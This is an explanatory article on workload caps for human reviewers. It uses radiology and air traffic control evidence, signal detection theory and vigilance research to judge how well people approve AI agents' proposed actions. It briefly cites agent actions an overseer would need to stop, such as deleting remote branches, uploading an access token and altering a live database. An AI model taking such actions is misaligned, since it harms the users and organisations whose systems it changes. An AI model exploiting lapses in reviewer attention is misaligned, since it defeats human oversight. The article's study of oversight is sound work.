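# Workload caps for human reviewers: evidence from radiology and air traffic control, applied to AI agent approvals

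## What is a workload cap, and what would it mean for one to work?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and changing records. Some of these actions can cause irreversible damage, so many organisations require a person to review them first. The agent proposes an action, which joins an approval queue, and a person allows or refuses it.

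The number of proposals can easily grow faster than the number of people reviewing them. The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent for programmers. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one engineer describes opening three or four sessions at once and checking on them when needed. That engineer can start a fourth session in a few seconds, but finding someone else to review its proposals takes much longer.

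A workload cap is an explicit upper limit on how much work a reviewer receives. People in radiology and air traffic control have worried about overloaded reviewers for much longer than anyone has supervised AI agents, and both fields have records of how errors vary with load. How well their experience applies to supervising AI agents depends partly on how similar the jobs are.

### Three reviewing jobs

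Breast screening supplies some of the best data on the work of radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, because screening programmes follow up the women they test. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied the English programme, where two qualified readers independently examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. The median examination took 36 seconds. Screening found cancer in 0.82 percent of the women, so a reader examines more than a hundred cases for each cancer found.

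An air traffic controller keeps aircraft a required distance apart. The controller watches a display, works out where each flight will be in a few minutes, gives pilots instructions by radio and hands each aircraft on to the next sector's controller. Talking takes up much of the job, and according to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), controllers who spend more than half their time communicating with pilots report that they are less aware of the traffic.

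People who approve an agent's actions are often busy with something else. Claude Code originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes developers making dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. Users approve 97 percent of the prompts, most of which are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of actions an attentive user should stop, such as deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, or attempting to change the structure of a live database. Since August 2026, an automated check has handled most approval decisions by default for individual and team subscribers, though Anthropic still recommends that people review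 high-stakes changes to production systems.

The biggest difference between the jobs is who sets the pace. The readers in the English programme decided how long to look at each case and when to take a break. Controllers have less freedom because an aircraft in flight cannot stop, but the National Research Council notes that they sometimes send aircraft into holding patterns to keep their own workload manageable, and that they spend less time on each aircraft under unexpected load. An agent can wait indefinitely for approval, though its work stays unfinished in the meantime. An approver's control over the pace is therefore closer to a radiologist's. Their cases are also similar, because both see mostly harmless items with a rare problem among them.

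### Three kinds of cap

A throughput cap limits how many items one reviewer handles per hour, shift or day. For example, a hospital would have a throughput cap if it let each radiologist interpret at most 80 scans in a shift.

A time-on-task cap limits how long a reviewer works before a compulsory break or the end of duty. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite two examples from outside radiology: airport baggage screeners take a break every 20 to 30 minutes, and people who examine cervical screening samples take one every 10 to 15 minutes.

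An intake cap limits how much work enters the system. Air traffic managers impose one when they hold departing aircraft on the ground until the airspace ahead has room. In an approval queue, an intake cap would require agents to stop and wait once, for instance, 20 proposals are pending.

None of these makes the work disappear. A throughput cap can produce overflow, the items left over once every reviewer has reached the limit, and somebody has to decide whether those items wait, go to another reviewer or pass unchecked. A break creates the same problem on a smaller scale unless a colleague covers it. An intake cap prevents a backlog at the reviewer by making other people wait, such as passengers in air traffic control or users in AI agent approvals.

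### Catch rate, false alarm rate and decision threshold

Judging whether a cap helps requires measuring how well people review. The catch rate, H, is the share of real problems that the reviewer detects, which doctors call sensitivity. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Both rates are needed, because an approver who refused every request would have a perfect catch rate but would also block every harmless request.

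Signal detection theory combines the two. Suppose every item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amounts follow a bell curve centred on zero for harmless items, and a bell curve of the same width but centred higher for real problems. The distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). The curves overlap, so some harmless items look worse than some real problems. The reviewer flags every item whose evidence exceeds a decision threshold, t.

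Let z be the inverse normal function, which turns a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. F is the part of the harmless curve that lies above t, so t = −z(F). H is the part of the problem curve above t, so z(H) = d′ − t. Putting these together gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and, if c stands for how far the threshold sits above the midpoint between the curves,

c = t − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

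A larger d′ means that the reviewer tells problems from harmless items more reliably. A larger c means more reluctance to flag anything. Take a reviewer whose results change between the start and the end of a shift (the numbers are illustrative):

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.842 | −1.645 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| End of shift | 0.70 | 0.024 | 0.524 | −1.977 | 2.50 | 0.73 |

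The reviewer has become more reluctant to flag items but discriminates as well as before. d′ has hardly moved, although the ten-percentage-point drop in the catch rate looks like fatigue. In a batch of 1,000 items with 10 real problems, the reviewer would catch 8 and wrongly flag about 50 harmless items at the start of the shift, but would catch 7 and wrongly flag about 24 at the end.

The two kinds of decline call for different remedies. If d′ falls, reviewers have become worse at telling problems from non-problems, and it is sensible to try less work or more rest. If only c rises, training might recover the lost catches without a cap. The National Research Council cites work in which training shifted the thresholds of radiologists reading chest X-rays, and a study by Bisseret in which expert controllers were more willing than trainees to call for a correction when they saw a conflict between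 aircraft. A cap that moved the reviewer from the second row of the table back to the first would raise the catch rate, but it would also double false alarms and would not improve discrimination. A manager who looked only at catches would call that cap a success.

The theory assumes that the reviewer looks at each item, so it does not fit someone who clicks "approve" without reading. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, points out that when a reviewer stops looking for a while, catches and false alarms both fall, which in the formulas resembles a stricter threshold combined with poorer discrimination. If the reviewer in the first row ignored half the items and approved them, H would fall to 0.40 and F to 0.025. The formulas would then give a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of about 1.1, even though the reviewer judged the items they did read the same way as before.

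### The vigilance decrement

The idea that reviewers need regular breaks owes much to research on radar observers in the Second World War. British airborne observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips that indicated German U-boats. They were well trained and had strong reasons to pay attention, but they missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

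Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the Clock Test, a laboratory version of the job that Mackworth built. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, which the participant had to report. Some people did this for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them. Detection dropped after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but those who rested after half an hour recovered completely.

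People detect fewer signals the longer they spend on a monitoring task, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's results led to a recommendation that shifts on tasks needing constant vigilance last no more than 30 minutes, an early cap on time spent on a task.

Shalev calls the decline drastic, while the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. The same chapter cites later work which found that, across many tasks, at least half of the eventual loss occurs within the first 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35. If that timing is right, a break at 30 minutes comes too late to prevent most of the decline. It would still spare people a long stretch at the lower level, which is worthwhile on a two-hour watch, but preventing the decline itself would require much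 shorter spells.

Researchers have also disagreed since 1963 about what declines. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Broadbent and Gregory found that year that observers became more reluctant to report signals while their ability to discriminate them (d′) held steady. J. Mackworth and Taylor, using a different clock task, found that d′ itself fell. In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, judged that a stricter threshold often explained the whole decrement. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of discrimination in the great majority of them, with its size depending on the type of task and how fast the items arrived. The question remains open, which makes it harder to justify breaks from the laboratory work, because the case for rest is stronger if discrimination falls.

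Another reason for caution in applying the Clock Test to medical images or agent approvals is that its signal, a skip of the pointer, was gone in an instant. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a mammogram stays in view until the reader chooses to move on. An approval prompt does too. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline over time when signals stay in view, but he was generalising from laboratory tasks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of this decline in real working conditions, with mixed results.

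### Rare problems

People miss rare things more often than common ones, however long they have been working. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the searches contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. After a long run of harmless items, people expect another harmless one, so they want more evidence before they flag anything. They may also stop searching sooner.

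When targets are rare, people mostly raise their threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "nothing there" when targets were rare, with no reliable change in d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets. The smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so the average may be too high. The effect was also stronger in experiments that told people after every item whether they had been right, and few reviewers outside a laboratory get that feedback.

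Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital screening service over nine months, then had six radiologists read all 100 in one session. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, readers missed 30 percent of the cancers in the normal workflow and 12 percent of the same cancers in the single session, where half the cases were positive. Extreme rarity seems to be even worse. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, drew on millions of searches by game players looking for illegal items. The players found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super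 Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

A cap does not directly change the proportion of harmful proposals an approver sees. If it cuts the load from 500 proposals a day to 50, that proportion stays the same unless someone selects the 50 by risk.

### Two tests for a cap

A cap can work in two senses, and it is easy to show the first and assume the second.

The first test is whether reviewers do better on each item they examine. Their catch rate should rise because they are better at telling real problems from harmless items, or at least without enough extra false alarms to outweigh the gain.

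The second test is whether reviewers catch more problems in total, counting the ones in the overflow. If harmful items are spread evenly through the queue and the overflow passes unchecked, the share of all problems caught is coverage (the share of items that a person reviews) multiplied by the catch rate. Suppose that agents propose 1,000 actions in a day and 10 are harmful. One reviewer rushes through all 1,000 with a catch rate of 0.50 and stops 5. A cap of 400 a day raises the catch rate to 0.80, an excellent result by the first test. But those 400 proposals contain only 4 harmful actions on average, so the reviewer stops 3.2, over a third fewer than before. To stop 5 again at the higher catch rate, the reviewer would have to get through 625 proposals. If two more reviewers under the same cap took the overflow, the three would stop 8, and the cap would pass both tests.

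## Do radiologists miss more when they read more cases in a shift?

A throughput cap can raise the catch rate only if people miss less when they have less to review. Radiology is a good field for testing this because hospitals record how many scans each doctor reads and often have a second doctor re-read some of them. Almost all the studies look back at shifts that happened to be busy or quiet, though one small experiment deliberately changed the reading pace.

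### Errors at one American hospital

*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed figures. It covers 16 neuroradiologists (radiologists who interpret CT and MRI scans of the brain, spine, head and neck) at a large academic centre between 2014 and 2020. The trade publication Radiology Business identifies the records as those of the University of California, Davis. All 16 had the same specialist training, read a similar mix of scans and took turns on the same services.

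The hospital identified errors from corrections that radiologists added to reports and from a standing check in which each radiologist on clinical duty re-read three randomly selected scans. Colleagues reviewed every suspected error before it was counted. The team found 643 errors, 590 of them clinically significant, or 2.36 for every 1,000 examinations.

They then looked at how the rate varied with shift volume, the number of examinations one radiologist interprets in one shift. They divided the shifts into two groups, then three, then four:

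| Groups | Examinations in the shift | Detected errors per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 26 or fewer | 1.59 |
| | 27 or more | 2.58 |
| Three | 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| | 20–28 | 1.88 |
| | 29 or more | 2.60 |
| Four | 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| | 25–66 | 2.44 |
| | 67–90 | 3.03 |
| | 91 or more | 2.07 |

In the two-group analysis, busier shifts had one more detected error per 1,000 examinations than quieter shifts. The difference is small in absolute terms but large in relative terms, since the odds of an error were 63 percent higher. The overall rate was 2.36 per 1,000, so more than three-quarters of all examinations must have fallen on busier shifts. If the error rate on busier shifts had matched the rate on quieter ones, the hospital would have recorded about 430 errors instead of 643.

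Two percentages in the paper are wrong. It gives the error rate at 67 to 90 examinations as "226% higher" than the rate at 19 or fewer, a figure Radiology Business repeated. The rates are 3.03 and 1.34, so the first is 126 percent higher. The paper also gives 57 percent as the possible drop in errors from limiting shifts to 19 examinations, but a fall from 2.36 to 1.34 is 43 percent.

### Is 26 a safe limit?

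Ivanovic and colleagues recommend limiting shifts to between 19 and 26 examinations, but these cutoffs are less certain than they look. The team tried every possible dividing line (in steps of four or ten for the finer splits) and kept the one that separated the error rates most sharply. This method would produce a cutoff even if risk rose smoothly from 11 examinations to 90, with no sudden change at the 27th. Picking the best of many candidates also makes the result look more statistically certain than it is. Even before allowing for that, the difference in error rates between shifts of 19 or fewer examinations and shifts of 20 to 28 could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

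The lower error rate on the busiest shifts doesn't show that heavy workloads are safe either. Few shifts had 91 or more examinations, and the team attributes the drop to the small sample. Radiologists may also be able to read that many scans only when most of them are easy.

The analysis did not adjust for shift length. Evening shifts at the hospital lasted 6 hours, weekday shifts 9, and weekend shifts 9 to 12. A radiologist who reads 26 scans averages 4.3 an hour on an evening shift and 2.2 on a 12-hour weekend shift, so the same cap per shift would allow very different working speeds. Professional bodies in Britain and Japan recommend hourly limits instead.

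It also did not adjust for case difficulty, which could bias the result in either direction. Ivanovic and colleagues suggest that busy shifts may contain more simple scans, such as normal head CTs. These would lower the error rate on busy shifts and hide some of the harm from high volume. But a shift may also be busy because many seriously injured patients arrived at once, and their scans are hard to read at any pace.

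A bigger problem is that the hospital found only a fraction of its errors. Ivanovic and colleagues cite published major error rates of 2 to 6 percent, but they detected a rate of only 0.24 percent. If the published rates applied at this hospital, it found between one in twenty-five and one in eight of its errors.

Reviewing every scan turns up far more errors. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) examined 993 overnight scans from a hospital trust in Nottingham. Residents, who are doctors training as specialists, wrote the first reports, and consultants reviewed all of them the next morning and disagreed with 14.5 percent. Among the 506 neuroradiology scans, 4.5 percent had a discrepancy that might have changed the patient's treatment, about twenty times the rate of clinically significant errors in the American data. The residents'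 inexperience probably explains only part of that gap.

Undetected errors would barely bias the comparison if the hospital found the same share of errors from busy and quiet shifts. But if radiologists made 32 errors per 1,000 examinations however busy they were, and the hospital found 5 percent of those from quiet shifts and 8 percent of those from busy ones, it would record 1.6 and 2.56 errors per 1,000, almost exactly the rates Ivanovic and colleagues reported. Nobody knows whether detection differed in this way, but it may have, for example if busy shifts included more emergency patients whose doctors soon noticed that a report was wrong. Counting only the errors found in the random re-reads would avoid the problem, though the sample would be smaller.

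### Busy shifts offer more chances to err

The same group had already published an analysis of shift volume using the same database. Shifts with an error averaged 46.58 examinations, and shifts without one averaged 34.09. Most of this gap would exist even if radiologists read just as accurately on busy days.

Suppose every examination carries the same small chance of an error. A shift with 60 examinations is then twice as likely to contain one as a shift with 30, simply because it has twice the exposure. Shifts with errors will therefore be busier on average. If shift volumes have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and errors are rare, the mean volume of the shifts with errors will be

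(μ² + σ²)/μ = μ + σ²/μ.

The error-free shifts had a mean of 34.09 examinations and a standard deviation of 18.60. If these shifts are typical of all shifts, the formula gives 34.09 + 10.15, or about 44 examinations, so exposure alone accounts for about 10 of the 12.5 examinations in the gap.

A later study by the group handled this bias better by comparing examinations instead of shifts. It compared 564 examinations with errors to 1,019 without, matched by radiologist and type of scan. An examination picked at random is also more likely to come from a busy shift, so the bias affects both groups equally. The examinations with errors came from shifts averaging 50.0 examinations, and the others from shifts averaging 45.4. (Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* mistakenly gives these figures in minutes.) The gap was 4.6 examinations,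 down from 12.5 in the raw comparison of shifts. It remained after adjustment for reading time, weekend work, emergency or inpatient cases and the involvement of trainees, so it is better evidence that volume matters than the raw comparison. The link appeared on weekdays but not at weekends, perhaps because there were fewer weekend cases.

In 84 percent of the earlier study's cases, the radiologist had overlooked the abnormality, and in the rest had seen it but misjudged it. Overlooked abnormalities came from shifts averaging 49.5 examinations, and misjudged ones from shifts averaging 43.3. Reading more examinations should create more chances for both kinds of error equally, so the difference suggests that a heavy load mainly makes people fail to notice things. In another set of neuroradiology errors, radiologists had been reading about 6 cases an hour when they overlooked something and about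 5 when they misjudged it.

These analyses all draw on overlapping errors from one hospital, apart from that last comparison. They can't count as independent confirmations of each other.

In 2023, Ömer Kasalak and colleagues at the University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands compared each radiologist's workload on the day of an error with that radiologist's own daily average. According to Allegretto's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?*, they collected 49 errors in CT reports and measured workload in relative value units, which give more weight to examinations that take more work. On days with an error, workload averaged 121 percent of the radiologist's normal level.

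Comparing each radiologist with their own average removes the effect of lasting differences in skill, speed and specialty. In a department with a slow, meticulous radiologist and a fast, careless one, pooled figures would link high volume to error even if neither radiologist's accuracy changed with workload. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* describes an argument that radiologists are both quicker and more accurate on the kinds of scan they have trained to read. If so, pooled figures would make a heavy workload look harmless. Comparing radiologists with their own averages does not remove the effects of whatever made a particular day busy, or of the mix of scans that came in.

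Kasalak and colleagues found that radiologists' workload on days when they made errors averaged 121 percent of their usual workload, significantly above 100 percent (p = 0.008). But a radiologist whose accuracy never changed would still make more errors on days with more scans, so the average on error days should exceed 100 percent anyway. This effect alone would produce an average of 109 percent if the standard deviation of a radiologist's daily output were 30 percent of its mean, and the observed 121 percent if it were 46 percent. Allegretto also notes that 15 of the 49 errors happened on days when the radiologist had done less than usual.

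In Radiology Business' *Diagnostic errors occur mostly when radiologists exceed their average daily production*, Kasalak and colleagues agree that the evidence does not support absolute limits, partly because some radiologists can handle more than others. They suggest that a limit relative to each person's average might work better, but they note that the average can change. If a department grew steadily busier, everyone's average and limit would rise together.

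### Total load and pace

Studies of residents avoid some of these difficulties. In many hospitals, residents write provisional reports at night and at weekends, and a senior radiologist later issues the final version. Comparing the two versions of every report catches far more errors than a spot check. But the senior radiologist may also miss things, perhaps more often when there are many reports to check.

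*Evaluating Resident On-Call Performance* (Wildman-Tobriner, Cline and colleagues, 2018) studied 518 weekend shifts at Duke University Hospital. It compared the two reports for each of 4,695 CT scans that included the abdomen and pelvis, and found 145 discrepancies (3.1 percent) that could have affected the patient's care in the short term. The odds of a discrepancy were about three times as high on shifts with at least 51 CTs as on shifts with 30 or fewer. The confidence interval runs from 1.19 to 6.46, so the true effect could be small or very large. These are odds per scan, so the increase isn't simply due to busy shifts having more scans.

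The team also counted the CTs that a resident read within 30 minutes before or after each scan. When that number was six or more, the odds of a discrepancy were 1.6 times as high as when it was five or fewer, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.3. This matters for the design of a cap, because a daily limit of 30 scans would not stop 10 of them from arriving in the same hour. According to Radiology Business' *High-volume shifts associated with increased discrepancy rates among radiology residents*, Duke changed its on-call schedule and added a coordinator to handle phone calls and questions during peak hours on some shifts. The coordinator takes over some of the residents' other work but does not reduce the number of scans.

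Pace may matter more than the total. *Effect of Work Hours, Caseload, Shift Type, and Experience* covers 13,424 readings by 20 residents at an American trauma centre, with 119 clinically significant discrepancies. The residents worked three types of shift:

| Shift | Length | Cases per shift | Cases per hour | Discrepancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight call | 15 hours | 41.3 | 2.8 | 0.79% |
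| Night float | 9 hours | 27.7 | 3.1 | 0.85% |
| Weekend day | 10 hours | 33.9 | 3.4 | 1.4% |

The overnight residents read the most cases per shift but had the lowest discrepancy rate. The rate rose with cases per hour, not cases per shift. This is weak evidence, because the weekend shifts had only 24 discrepancies and differed from the overnight shifts in many other ways.

The paper also reports that a higher hourly caseload raised the odds of a discrepancy by a factor of 1.6, after adjustment for seniority, type of shift and weekends. But its odds ratios are hard to reconcile with the raw counts. Overnight call had a slightly lower discrepancy rate than night float, yet the unadjusted odds ratio gives overnight call 20 percent higher odds of a discrepancy. The confidence intervals also seem too narrow for 119 discrepancies. Both problems could arise if the calculation in effect scored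 whole shifts instead of single readings, which would bring back the exposure problem. The direction of the result is plausible, and an analysis of 2.9 million examinations also linked faster work to errors, but the figure of 1.6 deserves little weight.

More recent work on emergency reports also suggests that pace matters. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior doctors corrected a slightly smaller share of reports from night shifts than from day shifts, though the difference was not statistically significant. Tiredness should have made the night reports worse, but the junior radiologists handled about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 during the day, and the paper suggests that the lighter load let them read more carefully. Their rest schedule may also have helped.

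### Studies that found no link

Some researchers have found no effect of volume. In *Increasing Neuroradiology Exam Volumes On-Call Do Not Result in Increased Major Discrepancies*, Verdoorn, Hunt and colleagues tracked residents' overnight CT readings at the Mayo Clinic from 2006 to 2010. The average number of neuroradiology CTs rose from 3.0 to 5.2 on a weeknight and from 5.4 to 7.6 on a weekend night. The rate of major discrepancies went from 2.7 to 2.3 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

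Even the later figures are far below the 51 or more CTs on Duke's busy shifts. The residents were also reading body scans, X-rays and ultrasound, which the count left out. Verdoorn and colleagues averaged their results over three-month periods, which could hide a bad night. The study is decent evidence that going from three to five head and spine scans a night does no obvious harm, but it has little bearing on a shift of 60.

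*Correlation Among On-Call Resident Study Volume, Discrepancy Rate, and Turnaround Time* reports no significant correlation between volume and major discrepancies in 1,133 examinations. The correlation was 0.35, which is not small, but there were only about 21 major discrepancies (1.85 percent), so the study had little chance of detecting a real effect.

The Nottingham scans show no clear pattern either. The busiest hour, 11 pm to midnight, had 135 scans over the three weeks and a discrepancy rate of 14.8 percent, close to the average for the whole night. This is a weak test because Dean and colleagues did not measure how much work each resident had at the time.

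Other studies have measured reading time instead of volume. Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at a London teaching hospital, took 57 scans whose reports had missed an abnormality. He matched each one to a scan of the same body part that the same person had reported correctly on another day, at about the same hour and with a similar reason for the scan. *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2020) gives average times of 25.8 minutes for the CT scans with a miss and 25.0 for the others. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. These times give no sign that people had rushed the scans they got wrong. But there were only 27 CT scans with misses, and times varied so widely that the true difference could be anything from about 8 minutes faster to 10 minutes slower for the scans with misses.

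The matched neuroradiology study even found that readings with errors took longer than those without, 16.3 minutes against 14.8. The researchers counted time from the end of the radiologist's previous report, so the figures include phone calls and coffee breaks. According to Diagnostic Imaging, they thought interruptions and complex cases might explain the result.

Differences in case difficulty make it hard to study how reading speed affects accuracy. Radiologists take longer to read hard scans and are more likely to misread them. Records of ordinary work can therefore link slow reading to more errors, even if every radiologist would make fewer errors by slowing down. Matching scans by body part and the reason for the scan removes only some of the difference in difficulty. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers have to set how fast radiologists read.

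### An experiment on reading speed

Ivanovic and colleagues cite an experiment of this sort from 2015. Its researchers sorted 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis into four levels of difficulty and measured the normal reporting time of each of five experienced radiologists. They then gave each radiologist a random set of 12 of these scans to report at normal speed, and a different set of 12, of similar difficulty, to report twice as fast.

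The five radiologists had 6 major misses in 60 cases (10 percent) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (nearly 27 percent) at double speed (p = 0.032). Four of the five did worse at double speed.

This is the best evidence that haste itself causes misses, because neither the difficulty of the scans nor the habits of the radiologists can easily explain the difference. But it is a pilot study, and its p-value treats the 60 cases at each speed as independent even though they came from only five people. Doubling someone's speed is also a much bigger change than most of what happens on a busy day. At the trauma centre described earlier, the hourly caseload on the fastest type of shift was only about a fifth higher than on the slowest. The researchers also counted misses but not false alarms, so the results can't show whether the hurried radiologists had become worse at telling abnormal from normal or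 had just reported fewer things.

A cap that slowed the radiologists back to normal speed would pass the first test, provided that false alarms did not rise too much. Whether it passed the second would depend on who read the scans they no longer had time for. If every scan contained one major finding, for example, the radiologists could catch 54 findings by reading 60 scans at normal speed, or 88 by reading 120 scans at double speed in the same time. Slowing down would therefore lower the total caught unless other radiologists read the remaining 60 scans. If they did so at normal speed, the total would be 108.

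The California hospital would also have needed extra staff. Its error-free shifts averaged 34 examinations, so reducing the average to 26 would have required roughly 30 percent more shifts. The hospital first tried to even out the most extreme workloads without adding shifts.

### Practice over a year

Radiologists can also read too few cases. Detecting a subtle cancer takes practice, and a study of Norway's breast screening programme found that radiologists performed best when they read between 4,000 and 10,000 screening mammograms a year. This is another observational result, and it may partly reflect the best readers taking on more work. Still, it supports setting a minimum workload as well as a maximum.

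The number of cases a radiologist reads in a year is a poor guide to how hard they work on a given day. At the English screening programme's median pace of 36 seconds per examination, 10,000 mammograms would take 100 hours. A radiologist could reach the same yearly total by reading them in 50 two-hour sessions or by rushing through them in a few exhausting weeks.

A daily cap can therefore conflict with the yearly minimum. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms once a week for 45 weeks a year, with a cap of 80 per session, would read at most 3,600, which is below the Norwegian range. Dividing the same mammograms among more people also gives each of them less practice. To have both short sessions and experienced readers, a programme would need to give fewer people more frequent sessions.

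## Does a radiologist's accuracy fall with time spent reading?

Time spent reading can mean the minutes since a radiologist's last break or the hours since the shift began. A break resets only the first, so a rule that requires a rest every half-hour and a rule that ends the shift after ten hours need separate evidence. Most of the evidence about breaks comes from breast screening, and most of the evidence about long hours comes from hospital night work.

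### A trial of reading order

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reported CO-OPS, a year-long randomised trial with 360 readers and about 1.19 million women in 46 English screening centres. About half of the readers were radiologists, and most of the others were radiographers with advanced training.

Two readers examine each batch, typically of about 35 women, and normally both start at the same end. If their attention fades, both are tired by the time they reach the last women in the batch. In the trial, software randomly assigned half of the batches to be read in opposite orders, so that one reader started with the women the other saw last. If readers tire within a batch, this should have helped each pair find more cancers.

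The programme detected cancer at nearly the same rate whether the readers worked in opposite orders (0.88 percent of women) or in the same order (0.87 percent). The confidence interval rules out a gain from opposite orders of more than about one cancer per 2,500 women. The recall rate and the number of disagreements between readers also barely changed.

This result alone doesn't prove that the readers stayed accurate, because two tired readers might miss the same difficult cancers in either order. The batches were also short, since forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes, hardly longer than the decline takes to develop in laboratory tasks. But many readers read several batches in a day, and reversing the order made no difference in the later ones. Within a batch, an individual reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the fortieth case as at the first, while the recall rate fell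 from 6.4 to 4.6 percent.

### Two hundred cases without a break

In their 2024 analysis of the trial's data, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined consecutive batches into longer sessions. They counted any gap of at least 20 minutes without a decision as a break and followed readers through up to 200 cases, more than two hours of work for most.

| Cases since the last break | Recall rate | Mean time per case |
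|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Readers got faster and recalled fewer women, with no statistically significant change in their cancer detection rate or sensitivity. Sensitivity also accounts for cancers found in the three years after screening, so almost all of the avoided recalls were false alarms. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the drop from the first to the last recall rate in the table would mean 28,400 fewer women recalled each year.

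The trial didn't assign readers to long or short sessions, so the pattern could have had other causes. For example, the women at the start of a batch may have had more suspicious mammograms. The trial's design helps to check this, because in half of the batches one reader went forwards and the other backwards. Recall rates and reading times fell for both readers, even though they read the same women's mammograms in opposite orders.

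The decline could also appear if quick readers who recall few women choose longer sessions. The later positions would then contain mostly their decisions, and the average recall rate would fall even if no reader's own rate changed. The team repeated the analysis using only sessions that reached a given length, and the decline remained at every length they tried. They also checked whether readers had moved difficult cases within the batch, and this did not explain the decline.

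These checks do not account for readers deciding for themselves when to stop. Someone who felt tired after 60 cases could take a break, which would keep that person's tired readings out of the data. The results therefore describe people who were willing to continue, and do not show what would happen if a manager made everyone read 200 cases in a row.

### A small loss in Norway

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, found that radiologists flagged fewer cancers later in a batch. They analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's screening programme, counting a 15-minute gap as a break between batches. Between the 10th and the 200th case in a batch, correctly flagged cancers fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings. False alarms fell much more, from 5.4 to 3.9 percent of readings. The radiologists raised nearly 40 fewer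 false alarms for each cancer they no longer flagged.

Reading order may partly explain why radiologists found fewer cancers later in a batch. Some seem to have read suspicious cases first, after a radiographer or the other reader had alerted them, which would leave fewer cancers to find in the rest of the batch. Radiologists correctly flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three cases of a batch, against 3.8 after the 66th case. When a radiologist opened just one case and then stopped, the rate was 47.7 per 1,000.

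Backmann and colleagues dropped the first three positions from their main analysis, but some of this sorting may have remained. The total number of cancers, both flagged and missed, falls from about 4.6 per 1,000 at the 10th case to 4.3 at the 200th. If the catch rate had not changed, that drop alone would have reduced the flagged cancers from 4.0 to about 3.7 per 1,000, which is most of the observed decline.

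The study, however, counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader had flagged it, and it left out cancers that emerged between screening rounds. If both readers missed more cancers late in a batch, those cancers would not be counted and the decline would look smaller than it was. The English analysis included cancers that emerged between rounds, so it is the better guide on this point.

Backmann and colleagues suggest that a batch of 60 to 70 cases might be about right. They base this on a reading time of 20 to 30 seconds per case and the laboratory finding that vigilance drops within the first half-hour. Their estimates show no turning point at that size, as the catch rate falls by about 0.2 percentage points for every ten cases both before and after the 60th. Using the same reading time, they derive a limit of 120 cases from European guidelines of 2006, which indicated that performance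 deteriorated after 30 to 40 minutes. They describe such recommendations as mainly expert opinion.

### A change of threshold

A shift in the decision threshold could produce both the English and the Norwegian results, even though they look contradictory. With a stricter threshold, radiologists raise fewer false alarms and miss a few more cancers, with no change in d′. The Norwegian estimates fit this pattern closely. The last two columns below give d′ and c, the strictness of the threshold, calculated from Backmann and colleagues' figures.

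| Position in batch | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

As the batch went on, radiologists required stronger evidence before calling an image abnormal, but they became hardly any worse at telling abnormal images from normal ones. In England, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also found that the threshold became stricter, without a corresponding change in d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart.

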